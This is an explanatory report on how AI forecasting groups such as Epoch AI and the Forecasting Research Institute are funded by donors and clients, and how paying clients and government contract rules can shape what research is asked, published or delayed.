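# Contract research and client revenue at AI forecasting groups

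## What forecasting groups sell, and who pays them now

A handful of organisations try to predict how fast artificial intelligence will advance and what effects it will have. They collect data on the computing power behind AI models, test what the models can do, survey experts and put probabilities on future events. Governments, journalists, investors and AI companies use the results, mostly without paying, and donors have covered most of the cost. Some groups now also sell part of their work, which brings in earned revenue, meaning payment for a product or service rather than a gift or grant.

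Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute. Its *Making sense of AI* describes how it started in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering information on hundreds of machine-learning models. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, runs benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI models) and publishes projections of AI trends. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and $5 million of spending that year.

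The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), also a nonprofit, studies forecasting itself. Its president is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting tournaments. FRI recruits forecasters and experts to estimate things such as the risk of nuclear war or of harm from AI, and it has designed a benchmark that measures how well AI systems forecast. It had eight full-time employees in 2024, according to its tax return on Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings.

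Metaculus is a website where members of the public give probabilities on questions, many about AI, and are scored once the answers are known. Good Judgment Inc. is a company that grew out of Tetlock's research and sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people whose past probability forecasts were among the most accurate in scored tournaments. RAND is a much older and larger American research organisation, funded mainly by government contracts. Forecasting, which has included a public crowd-forecasting programme, is a small part of its work.

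### What the payer gets

The kinds of income differ in what the payer gets back.

A grant pays for work that the funder hopes will do some good, but the funder gets no exclusive product, and the results are usually public. Many grants are for a named project. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, gave FRI $1,071,000 over two years to set up a panel of experts who forecast AI capabilities, adoption and economic effects. General support is a grant not tied to a particular project, and groups value it because they decide how to spend it. Funders use the label loosely, though. In *Forecasting Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy classifies $10,080,000 as general support but then describes the work it has in mind: methods for forecasting existential risks, estimates of those risks, and early warning signals.

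Contract research is research that a client orders and pays for under a contract naming what the group will deliver, such as a report, a dataset or a set of test results. Epoch AI's sales page, *Work with our experts*, offers trend reports, model evaluations, data collection, new benchmarks, monitoring of individual data centres, and briefings. It also offers a retainer, which is a regular fee for access to experts when the client needs them, with answers within 24 hours. A retainer client pays for priority access without ordering a particular piece of research.

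Subscribers pay regularly for a product that the seller makes for many buyers, so no single buyer commissions its contents. A data licence lets the buyer use a dataset on stated terms while the seller keeps ownership. Epoch AI gives most of its data away, but in *What is Epoch?* (2025) its director, Jaime Sevilla, suggested something close to a licence, in which any AI company could pay a fee for access to future benchmarks.

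The same payment can be described as a gift or a sale. Epoch AI's list of donors includes Sentinel Bio, a biological risk funder, which gave $80,000 in 2024 and $85,000 in 2025 for tracking AI models in biology. But in June 2025 Sevilla cited the group's work for Sentinel Bio as an example of a paid service, in which Epoch AI gave the client a brief private report and made the data public.

Donors also buy services. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind* reproduces Open Philanthropy's note on a payment of $121,124 to Hypermind, a forecasting company, under a contract to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. The funder remarked that it does not typically publish pages for contractor agreements, so public pages give a more complete record of the gifts forecasting groups receive than of their sales.

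### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI names its donors and its clients on one public page, Epoch AI's *Funders*. The donor half covers gifts of $70,000 or more, and every entry except one, from Schmidt Sciences, carries an amount. Added up by donor, the entries come to this:

| Donor | Dates | Listed total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | June 2022 to October 2026 | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
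| Survival and Flourishing Fund | May and October 2026 | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | September 2024 and September 2025 | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
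| All listed amounts | | $50,056,707 | 100% |

Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's total is a single grant of $22,732,096, dated October 2026. Without any of the October 2026 entries, the funder's share is still 93.5%. The missing amounts are also unlikely to matter much, because Schmidt Sciences and all the donors below the $70,000 line would together have to have given another $3.1 million to bring the share under 90%. The recorded small gifts are very small. Manifund's *Epoch AI*, a page on a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, lists donations to the group's appeal that total $5,975.

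Most of the big donor's money, about $44.2 million, is general support not tied to any project, so on paper Epoch AI chooses nearly all of its own work. The rest went to named purposes: $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing, $70,000 for improvements to a mathematics benchmark, and $188,558 for what Open Philanthropy called "worldview investigations" related to AI.

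Still, Coefficient Giving and Epoch AI are closer than the paperwork suggests. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the funder's work on AI governance and policy, told Epoch for its impact report that its publications often supply numbers for the funder's analysis of AI timelines, which affects where its AI grants go. When Epoch launched in 2022, it named Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, as an adviser, and by January 2026 he was one of four people on its board. Neither fact is evidence that the funder steers Epoch's work. A donor that relies on a group's numbers has a reason to want them right, and it will also notice quickly when they change.

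Besides receiving gifts and fees, Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. It does not say how large the holding is.

### Epoch AI's clients

Epoch AI lists its clients' names, the years, and a few words on each job. It does not disclose what they paid, and it says it may omit engagements under $30,000.

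Thirteen organisations appear there, with 17 entries between them. Four of them build leading AI models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic) and account for eight entries, including FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. Three are public bodies: the EU AI Office, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state research funder. Two are investors, Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital. The others are the AI Index at Stanford, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the AI testing nonprofit METR, and Blitzy, a software company.

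By count, close to half of the listed client work is for companies whose progress Epoch AI measures. Their share of the revenue could be quite different, because a consultation takes up one line on the page, and so does FrontierMath, for which Epoch AI enlisted more than 70 mathematicians.

The impact report contains one figure that may help estimate how much clients paid. Epoch AI raised $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators" in 2025, a year with 13 commissioned projects and consultations. The listed donations dated 2025 total $9,955,000, which leaves about $345,000, or roughly 3%, for all the paid work, the Schmidt Sciences gift and the small donors.

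Epoch AI's client income in 2025 was probably more than $345,000, because its totals for gifts and for all money raised seem to be counted differently. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI*, a grant record from the foundation behind much of Coefficient Giving's money, dates the award of one $4,132,488 grant to February 2025, while Epoch AI dates it to April 2024. If that grant is counted in 2025, the listed gifts come to $14.1 million, more than the total the group says it raised. One total may count money when it is awarded and the other when it is paid. If so, client income could have been several times $345,000.

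American nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990 or a shorter version of it, which lists their income from services separately as programme service revenue. Civic Intelligence's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces Epoch AI's return for 2024, which lists $100,000 in programme service revenue and $80,010 in contributions. On a quick reading, these figures suggest that Epoch AI is mainly a business, with a few donors.

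The 2024 return covers only a small part of the group's spending that year. Until early 2025 Epoch AI worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes in money on behalf of a younger project (Rethink Priorities had that role at the 2022 launch). The return is the first from Epoch AI's new, separate corporation, which spent $84,231 in 2024. Epoch AI says its spending rose 70% to $5 million in 2025, which implies the whole group spent about $2.9 million in 2024.

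US tax rules for this type of charity exclude from "public support" whatever a single customer pays above $5,000 or 1% of the year's support, whichever is greater. Epoch AI excluded $95,000 in this return, which is possible only if one client paid the entire $100,000. The return for 2025 should be the first to cover most of the operation, and it will be a far better guide to what Epoch AI earns than anything it has published so far.

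### The Forecasting Research Institute's grants

FRI reported no programme service revenue for 2023 or 2024 on its 2024 return. Contributions made up $3,014,850 of its $3,099,314 in revenue for 2024, about 97%, and nearly all the rest was investment income.

Open Philanthropy funded much of this work. It paid for planning work by Tetlock in October 2021, and in December 2022 it awarded FRI $6,305,675 over three years, a figure that Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* copies from the funder's records. It also made smaller awards: $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagree about AI, $75,000 as a prize for the write-up of a 2022 tournament on existential risk, $60,000 to analyse accuracy in past forecasting competitions and, according to its own records, $100,000 for a benchmark of language models as forecasters. It then funded the expert panel and, in February 2025, awarded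 the $10,080,000. Excluding the planning grant, the awards total about $17.8 million.

When a group has no clients, its income depends on when donors give. FRI received $5,352,800 in contributions in 2022, $225,000 in 2023 and $3,014,850 in 2024. Its spending rose from $1.4 million in 2023 to $2.3 million in 2024, and it ran a deficit of $1.2 million in 2023. Some of the swing in contributions is due to bookkeeping, since organisations that keep accounts as FRI does often record a multi-year grant when the donor commits to it. FRI presumably planned to cover the 2023 deficit with money from 2022. None of its net assets carried donor restrictions at the end of 2023, but $2,655,151 of $5,030,768 did a year later.

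### Why groups look for clients

In his 2025 essay, Sevilla gave three reasons for taking paid work. It subsidises the public work, leads the group to more urgent and relevant projects, and brings client feedback that improves the results. Epoch AI also aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, because otherwise its donors would in effect be paying part of the client's bill.

Some evidence supports the argument from feedback. Google DeepMind commissioned a paper on how to compare AI models tested on different benchmarks, and the method helped Epoch AI launch its Epoch Capabilities Index, a free public measure that combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI also says that it learned enough from working with EPRI to produce more accurate work on energy demand. The subsidy is harder to judge because Epoch AI does not publish its profits from client work, though it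 says it puts all of them back into its mission.

Grants can also end abruptly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered around $8–10 million for projects that use AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, with a deadline of 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. It has listed the fund as inactive since 30 March, but still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

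That decision is a bigger risk to FRI than to Epoch AI. The funder classed FRI's $10,080,000 grant under forecasting and its general support for Epoch AI under risks from advanced AI. FRI's grant runs for three years from early 2025, so the institute will probably have to seek its next large grant from grantmakers whose main subject isn't forecasting.

Sevilla's reasons do not include dependence on one donor, although that is the reason the figures best support. At the end of its first year, Epoch reported that it had received $1.96 million, all from one Open Philanthropy grant, and was seeking $6.07 million more over two years. The next large grant on its list, $6,922,565 in April 2023, also came from Open Philanthropy.

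In January 2026 Epoch AI described paid engagements as a complement to donations, asked for $3 million and said it could use a further $10 million. By October Coefficient Giving had given it a single grant of $22.7 million, about four and a half times the group's 2025 spending and 227 times what the client in its 2024 tax return paid.

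## What a paying client can influence

Epoch AI could certainly carry on after losing a client that pays a small fraction of what Coefficient Giving gives. But that client may have chosen the question for its own report, or decided whether anyone else could read the answer. A large donor may do neither, even if it is the only payer the group could not carry on without.

People who call a research group independent can mean at least five things. The group may be free to choose its questions, choose its methods and data, reach its own conclusions, or decide whether and when to publish. It may also be able to survive losing whoever is paying.

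A contract researcher can be free to reach its own conclusions while having little say over which questions it studies or whether its reports are published. Weaver (1989), in *The changing world of think tanks*, described three main models for a think tank: the university without students, the contract researcher and the advocacy tank. According to Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016), contract researchers, like universities without students, rely on academics and aim at objective analysis, but the government agencies that hire them largely set their agendas and control the release of many of their reports. Weaver thought that mixing the models could be difficult. Epoch AI mixes them by taking both grants and commissions.

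### Influence without a changed number

A paying client may have the most influence through the choice of question. In *Evaluation under contract*, the LSE GV314 Group (staff and students at the London School of Economics) surveyed 204 academics who had done commissioned research for the British government. When the researchers devised the questions themselves, 23% of their reports supported the policy, compared with 50% when officials set the questions and 57% when the two sides wrote them together. Later contact with officials and requests to change the draft made no clear difference.

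The gap doesn't prove that officials rigged the questions. They may write tighter questions for policies that are already working, and the figures rest on the academics' own accounts of their work. Still, a forecasting client could also influence a group's work by choosing the questions. A chip maker could ask how much computing power AI developers will want in 2030 and never ask how likely they are to buy too much of it. The group might answer honestly, but the work would take up staff time that it could have spent on the chance of a glut.

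Clients often control methods through budgets. The LSE GV314 Group cites earlier research on English health policy, in which departments specified satisfaction measures and comments from service providers. These tend to make a programme look better than a randomised trial would. Some of the survey's respondents reported more direct interference. One said officials had replaced the whole sample of case studies, so that people sympathetic to the policy were more likely to appear in it.

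*Research Ownership, Communication of Results, and Threats to Objectivity in Client-Driven Research* (Metcalf, 1998) describes a study of school lunches by Mathematica Policy Research, the contract research firm Metcalf ran, for the US Department of Agriculture. The researchers thought their best estimate was one that corrected statistically for possible differences between children who eat school lunches and those who don't. The correction removed most of the programme's apparent effect on nutrients but left the increase in fat. Department staff wanted the report to give only the uncorrected comparisons, which the researchers had also calculated.

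Clients can also change how a report presents its findings without changing the findings. In 1986 the same department published an evaluation of WIC, a nutrition programme for women, infants and children, after replacing the contractor's summaries with a compendium written by its own staff. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later called the compendium misleading.

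Most requests are milder. Officials asked just over half of the British academics for at least one substantial change to a draft. Of the 89 who described their response, 5% refused, 20% complied and 74% compromised. Reports that went through a compromise were supportive only slightly more often than those that drew no request (52% against 46%), and many respondents said they conceded on wording but not on substance. Academics have a reputation for independence to protect, though, so some may have remembered resisting more than they did.

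A client that controls release can shape what the public learns without changing the wording. Metcalf recounts how a pharmacy professor's study, submitted in 1990, found a company's expensive thyroid drug equivalent to three cheaper ones. The company invoked a confidentiality clause and forced the professor to withdraw an article 12 days before a journal was due to publish it. The article did not appear until 1997. Metcalf also imagines a client that tests a training scheme at ten sites in ten separate studies, five of which show a benefit. If the client releases only those five, the public record is wrong even though each study is sound. With AI forecasts, a client may only need to delay release, since a forecast of next year's models is worth little after being held back for eight months. Groups therefore bargain over contract terms that protect publication.

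A client can put pressure on a group just by deciding later whether to pay for more work, and the group's ability to survive losing that client depends on the organisation as a whole. After the school lunch study, department staff wrote a review criticising Metcalf's firm, intending to influence its chances of winning future federal contracts. Metcalf argues that a firm serving successive administrations can withstand this because its reputation for objectivity keeps it in business.

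That argument suits a firm with many clients better than a group with one dominant payer. Brookings calls an institution "quasi-independent" if one donor, interest group or contracting agency provides most of its money and has significant influence over its operations. Epoch AI meets the funding criterion, since nearly all its listed gifts come from Coefficient Giving, but the public record doesn't show whether Coefficient Giving has that kind of influence.

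### Requests, anticipation and selection

A paying client can influence a report in several ways. One is direct pressure, such as asking the group to drop a table. Another is anticipation, in which staff soften a finding unasked because they want the contract renewed. A third is selection, which happens before any work starts, when clients hire only groups whose views already suit them.

All of these seem to occur in nuclear weapons policy. *No such thing as a free donation* combined interviews with a survey of whether 45 leading think tanks took money from nuclear contractors or from governments that favour nuclear deterrence. Effectively all of them did, so the researchers couldn't compare funded groups with unfunded ones, and the evidence that the money changed the think tanks' work comes from the interviews. Responsible Statecraft (2023) summarised the interviews as showing that outright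 censorship was rare, though one former employee recalled a project that ended at a major funder's request. The researchers also found self-censorship and what they called perspective filtering, which roughly match anticipation and selection.

Outsiders have some chance of detecting direct pressure, because a request leaves emails, marked-up drafts and witnesses. They usually need a leak or a public-records law to get this evidence. Metcalf could discuss the school lunch dispute only because parts of it appeared in the performance review, which his firm obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. He notes that contractors have no equivalent protection with private clients.

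Without documents, outsiders may be unable to settle an accusation that a funder influenced a decision. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn, who ran its anti-monopoly programme. Google and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, were among New America's biggest funders. According to GBH's *Who Controls Think Tanks* (2017), New America said that Google had nothing to do with the decision and attributed it to Lynn's working relationships with colleagues.

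Anticipating what a client wants leaves even less evidence, since nobody sends a request and staff may not notice that they are doing it. The LSE GV314 Group, which calls this "docility", looked for it indirectly, reasoning that officials would have less need to supervise experienced contractors closely if those contractors had learned to please. Among experienced academics, 84% avoided heavy supervision, compared with 71% of those on their first contract, but the difference was not statistically significant.

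Selection by clients is easier to see when a group names them, as Epoch AI does, because readers can check what the group was publishing before a client hired it. They still can't see which groups the client turned down. Legal Planet's *Think Tanks on the Auction Block* (2013) quotes a New Republic report that donors who dislike the results increasingly move their money to "more compliant think tanks".

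Research can be slanted even when the people producing it are honest, if a client influences who is hired. In *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, Agrawal and Chen (2012) mention a stock analyst whom Merrill Lynch reportedly hired in 1999 at the suggestion of the chief executive of Tyco, a company the analyst would cover. His predecessor had been highly critical of Tyco. The new analyst became its cheerleader, though he may have believed everything he wrote.

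One way to tell honest enthusiasm from deliberate slanting is to compare two things that the same person publishes. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) compares the stock recommendations and earnings forecasts of analysts whose employers helped the companies they covered sell new shares. Small investors followed the recommendations, while large investors followed the forecasts. An analyst who simply liked a company too much should be too optimistic in both, but these analysts gave more positive recommendations than others did and lower earnings forecasts, which a company can more easily beat. Outsiders could try a similar test on a forecasting group only if both its paid and its unpaid work are public.

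### Three invented cases

A paying client can influence which findings are published, which questions are studied, and whether a group's funding continues, even if it never changes a conclusion. A defence ministry might pay a group to estimate when AI systems will be able to run cyberattacks unaided, leave the conclusion alone, and keep the report secret. An AI company might commission a public report on how fast its models' mathematics scores have risen, knowing that they have risen a lot. A foundation might give a group money with no conditions on its work, but the group would have to reapply every two years.

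| Freedom | Secret report | Flattering question | Renewable grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Ministry chooses | Company chooses | Group chooses |
| Method and data | Group chooses | Group chooses, if it gets the data | Group chooses |
| Conclusion | Group decides | Group decides | Group decides, perhaps with renewal in mind |
| Publication | Ministry decides | Public by agreement | Group decides |
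| Surviving the payer's exit | Depends on the fee | Depends on the fee | In doubt every two years |

The secret report may be excellent advice. Metcalf separates confidential consulting, which a client uses internally, from research meant as evidence for other people, and he thinks a firm can do both if the client must choose one beforehand. The ministry has bought consulting, which becomes a problem if a minister later quotes the report's most convenient line, because nobody can check the rest. Epoch AI prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

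The company's report is more likely to mislead the public, even though readers could inspect its data and method and find nothing wrong. They couldn't read a report that nobody commissioned, perhaps one on tasks where the same models have barely improved. A note saying who wrote the question would help them.

The grant can influence the group's work only through anticipation or selection. Someone writing in month 20 of the grant, on a subject where the foundation has published strong views, may choose a gentler title. According to Epoch AI's own list, its large general-support grants from Coefficient Giving have come 10 to 18 months apart, so the group has rarely been far from its next renewal. An outsider could not tell from the record whether its staff have ever softened a paper for this reason.

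### Why forecasts are harder to police

The risk of getting caught and losing clients is a weak deterrent against slanting forecasts of distant events, though it is the usual answer to worries about paid research. Suppose a group tells a client in 2026 that some AI capability has a 30% chance of arriving by 2032, and the client's contract runs year by year. The client will decide on at least five renewals before the 2032 deadline.

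Even then, a single outcome proves little, because a 30% forecast is consistent with the event happening or not happening. If the group knew the true chance was 20% but published 30% to please the client, about two of ten such events would happen where the forecasts implied three, and nobody would notice. Across 64 independent questions, about 13 events would happen instead of the implied 19, a gap of two standard deviations, which is roughly where statisticians start to take a difference seriously. A group is unlikely to have 64 independent questions about AI in 2032, since many of the answers depend on the same progress in AI.

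Stock analysts are a useful comparison because they make both near and distant forecasts about the same companies. Agrawal and Chen collected more than 170,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings and more than 38,000 of long-term earnings growth, made between 1994 and 2003. They compared these with the shares of each employer's revenue that came from investment banking and from brokerage. Brokerage earns a firm commissions when its customers trade, so the firm profits from forecasts that excite buyers. Neither share was related to the accuracy or bias of the quarterly forecasts, but analysts at firms that relied more on brokerage were more optimistic about long-term growth. Agrawal and Chen suggest that analysts worry more about their reputations when events can quickly refute a forecast.

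The evidence on paying clients is more mixed. Investment banking clients are the closer parallel to a client that commissions a forecast, and Agrawal and Chen found no systematic effect from relying on them. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, found that analysts gave more favourable growth forecasts, but not generally higher earnings forecasts, to companies their employers underwrote. But companies may pick underwriters whose analysts already like them. In a similar comparison, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found no significant difference in long-term growth forecasts, which they describe as often vague and hard to verify.

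If a group publishes and scores many forecasts that come due within a year, readers can catch a consistent bias before many contracts come up for renewal. But the stock analysts' quarterly forecasts showed no sign of the conflict of interest that biased their long-term ones, so a good short-term record doesn't show that a forecast about 2032 is unbiased.

A group can narrow the gap by publishing what its distant forecast implies for the next year or two, such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing power. If these short-term forecasts keep erring in the client's favour, readers can become suspicious before 2032. The group also has to keep its old forecasts public. Otherwise it could quietly revise them as the date approached and finish with an accurate forecast after years of slanted ones.

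## Government commissions and limits on publishing

A forecasting group that advises a government may be unable to keep its old forecasts public if it has promised not to reveal what the officials asked. Groups still want the work because governments write the rules for AI. Epoch AI, for example, prefers clients who make important decisions about the technology, "especially in government". A ministry is also less likely than an AI company to have a product to promote, but it has policies to defend and can use secrecy laws that a company cannot.

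### How a government buys a forecast

A grant usually gives the researcher the most freedom. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its Challenge Fund offered outside researchers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to Intelapp's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, a copy of the official notice. AISI set the priority areas, and applicants proposed the projects. Grants like this suit research that officials would like done, but they are little use to an official who needs an answer within two weeks.

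In 2025 the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable AI models under the EU's AI Act, invited bids for work to help it assess those models' risks. The Future of Life Institute reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* that the tender was worth €9,080,000 and divided into six lots. Five cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The other is for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

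FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes three years of work, including developing risk scenarios with the AI Office, testing models and briefing the Commission on new developments. The scenarios and regular briefings are close to what forecasting groups sell, though little of the work involves putting probabilities on dated events. A small group can take part without bidding for the whole job, since this consortium has three members and three subcontractors.

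A framework contract sets the suppliers and general terms in advance, so officials can order specific jobs later. AISI has planned one with several suppliers for research on advanced AI, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*. The UK government also uses dynamic purchasing systems, which are similar but stay open to new suppliers. DSIT (2025) used one to buy a seven-week "AGI/ASI Assessment Study" from RAND Europe for £49,800. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, and ASI is artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

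Officials can also sign a standing agreement with one supplier. A two-year, £3 million contract with the consultancy Frontier Economics lets AISI define projects as its research needs emerge (DSIT, 2025). The supplier therefore accepts the main terms, possibly including those on publication, before it knows most of the research questions.

The quickest way for officials to commission work is a direct award, in which they choose a supplier without a competition. They often use it for consultations, where they want an expert's time and advice more than a finished report. Small contracts may need little justification. DSIT (2025) spent £50,000 this way on up to two modelling consultants, who were to work part-time as "virtual members" of its AI analysis team. Larger sums need a legal reason, often that nobody else can do the work. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* justified a £155,011.76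 award to Rethink Priorities on the grounds that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could provide the service.

Rethink Priorities is a research nonprofit and Epoch AI's former fiscal sponsor. Its contracts with DSIT show how a supplier can move from one route to another:

| Date | Work | How DSIT chose the supplier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Assessing and forecasting AI developments | Direct award | £66,201 |
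| February 2024 | Tasks for testing AI systems | Direct award | £155,012 |
| December 2024 | Private cybersecurity tests for AI models | Order under a purchasing system | £817,500 (estimated first-year charges) |
| July 2025 | Research and testing on cyber and autonomous capabilities | Competition with 18 bids | £5,000,000 |

DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records the largest contract, which went to the group's British arm and is worth about 75 times as much as the £66,201 forecasting study. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%, and the other 17 bidders had a chance to win, so favouritism is not the obvious explanation. DSIT may have liked the earlier work. Still, a group writing a forecast for a department that might later offer it millions has a reason to avoid annoying its officials.

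In October 2025 DSIT gave SaferAI, a French nonprofit, a £63,542.92 contract to review AISI's methods for assessing risk, according to the department's *Justification* (2025). It awarded the contract without a competition. AISI belongs to DSIT, so SaferAI was reviewing part of its own client, which can be awkward even when the sum is small. SaferAI is also a member of FAR.AI's consortium, and having a second government as a client may make it easier to be blunt with the UK.

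### Epoch AI's government clients

Epoch AI's best-documented government job was for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British research funder. ARIA commissioned work on trends in computing power, and the 2025 product appears in the client list as a short analysis of generations of GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models. Epoch AI gave ARIA a brief private report and released the data, as it did for Sentinel Bio.

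Other researchers can use the data to check the trends and to answer questions that ARIA never asked, but they can't use it to check the advice. If Epoch AI had relied on weak reasoning to tell ARIA that the trends supported a particular investment, the public dataset would not reveal the mistake. A consultation may also produce no new data to release, because it may consist of a few calls in which experts explain work they have already published.

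Epoch AI has worked repeatedly for DSIT to inform the department's policy decisions. It lists the work as consultations in 2024/25, without giving the subject or the fee, and procurement records don't make clear what it did. DSIT (2024) published a notice for the forecasting study in the table above, which ran from 8 January to 28 March 2024. Officials raised the study's price by half, from £44,134 to £66,201. Rethink Priorities was Epoch AI's fiscal sponsor at the time and could have signed the contract on its behalf. But Rethink Priorities also had its own researchers, and the notice doesn't name the people who did the work. Anyone adding up a sponsored group's government income from such notices could easily miss some of its contracts or include someone else's.

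Epoch AI lists "technical consultations" for the EU AI Office in 2026, again without stating their subject. At the time, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the AI Act's compute threshold, which uses the amount of computing that went into training a model to help decide whether it faces extra duties. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to an update.

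There is no public evidence that Epoch AI advised on the threshold, although the group does answer this sort of question. As an example of its policy work, it describes estimating how many developers a threshold would affect and pointing out that regulators would have to raise the number to keep the scope narrow. Epoch AI doesn't make policy recommendations or lobby. In a dispute like this one, however, an estimate can influence the decision much as a recommendation would, and if the Commission alone had seen such an estimate, the governments asking for a change could not have questioned it.

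Before accepting a client, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over "publishable outputs". This test is useful for reports but offers less protection for private advice, where there may be no publishable output and only the client can see whether the group stayed independent. Outsiders face a similar problem with the Forecasting Research Institute, which has briefed British and American agencies and says it cannot share many of the details.

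### American rules on releasing results

The US government's general purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, include a standard clause on rights in data, FAR 52.227-14. "Data" covers most kinds of recorded information, including reports. The clause lets the contractor publish data that it first produces under the contract, unless an exception applies. The government receives broad rights in the same material, so either side can generally release it without the other's agreement.

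*Rights in Data—General* (2007), a version of the clause for the US Agency for International Development, keeps the right to publish but excludes material that falls under export control or national security law. It also lets the contract set further limits, so an official who wants to control release may only need to add a sentence to the contract. A group that wants to publish has to look for that sentence before signing. These exceptions matter most to groups doing sensitive work.

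Under national security law, governments can classify information, which restricts it to people with clearance. This will rarely affect a forecast built from public data. If officials give a forecasting group classified evidence to improve a forecast, the result may be classified too, and the group may be unable to publish even its final probability. Export controls can also restrict unclassified technical information, particularly when a foreigner would receive it. These controls could affect a test of whether an AI model helps people make weapons, but they are much less likely to affect a projection of how many chips companies will buy.

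Defence contracts can be stricter. Before the recent overhaul of US purchasing rules, a Defense Department clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, barred contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a contract without written approval. It made exceptions for information already in the public domain and for projects that the contracting officer had determined in writing to be fundamental research. The clause could therefore have removed most of the general right to publish that a forecasting group had under another clause of the same contract.

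The overhaul has also revised the general rules on patents, data and copyright. The law firm PilieroMazza, in a note carried by PubKGroup, said most of the changes were made to simplify the language but warned that a few would affect intellectual property. Groups can't safely assume that a new contract will repeat the terms of an old one.

Agencies have also written their own publication terms. *Publication of Research Results* (1999), a clause for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, allows researchers to publish in refereed journals and present papers at meetings. But it requires them to follow the agency's procedures for releasing any information about the work, oral or written. The agency can end the contract over a breach, even if the information was neither false nor secret.

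Other American rules encourage publication. In 2013 the White House science office told agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development to widen public access to the results. To help carry out that policy, the Department of Defense (2024) proposed new contract clauses that would require contractors to send their final peer-reviewed manuscripts to a central defence archive. This would do little to make forecasts public, because a group that briefs an official on next year's AI models seldom turns the briefing into a journal article.

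### Britain and the EU

Britain's main publication rule for commissioned research binds departments, not contractors. The *Publication protocol* of Government Social Research, the profession for social researchers in government, calls for departments to publicly and promptly release research they conduct or commission, and to publish research protocols and analysis plans in advance. Publishing plans in advance could be valuable for forecasting because it would show which questions a department asked before anyone knew the answers. The protocol is still in use. MHCLG, the housing ministry, cited its publication requirements in a statement for 2025 to 2026.

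The protocol covers only some government AI work. Separate public bodies and agencies don't have to follow it, so ARIA is probably exempt. DSIT is a department and has to follow it when commissioning social research, as does AISI, which is part of DSIT. A survey of how companies use AI would clearly count as social research. A forecast of job losses probably would too, but an estimate of how fast chips improve probably wouldn't, even if the same forecasting group produced both.

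Private advice is even further from these rules. The UK government's *Guidance to implement the Concordat to Support Research Integrity within government* concerns a national agreement on honest research. It excludes briefings for ministers or officials that draw on research to meet a specific information need, though wider standards still apply to them. The guidance covers conduct and does not directly address publication, but it shows how officials separate research from briefing. Much of what Epoch AI calls consultation would count as briefing.

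Officials can commission research for publication. DSIT awarded £720,000 to Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, to support the 2025/26 edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). The report is meant to inform governments and the public in many countries, so keeping it private would defeat its purpose.

The EU tender is more restrictive for a group that builds tests. According to a summary by AuftragSelect, a German tender site, the notice includes new evaluation tools that are to be "private to the Commission". The restriction makes sense because a developer that knew the test problems could train its model on them. But a group that normally publishes its benchmarks would have to accept that outsiders couldn't examine this one, and that its results might reach the public only through a regulator's decision.

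### Delay and cancellation

Publishing delays can make a forecast useless even when nobody intends them. Reports wait in queues for ordinary reasons, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an office is slow or is holding a report back on purpose.

Basic information about a contract is sometimes published late. AISI hired an organisation called Smarter Society to administer a £2.3 million fund for outside tests of AI models. The contract began in October 2024 and had an end date of 31 March 2025, but DSIT (2025) dated its notice 9 October 2025. The RAND Europe notice appeared while that study was still running. It gives the price but describes the work only as an "AGI/ASI Assessment Study for AI", without listing the research questions.

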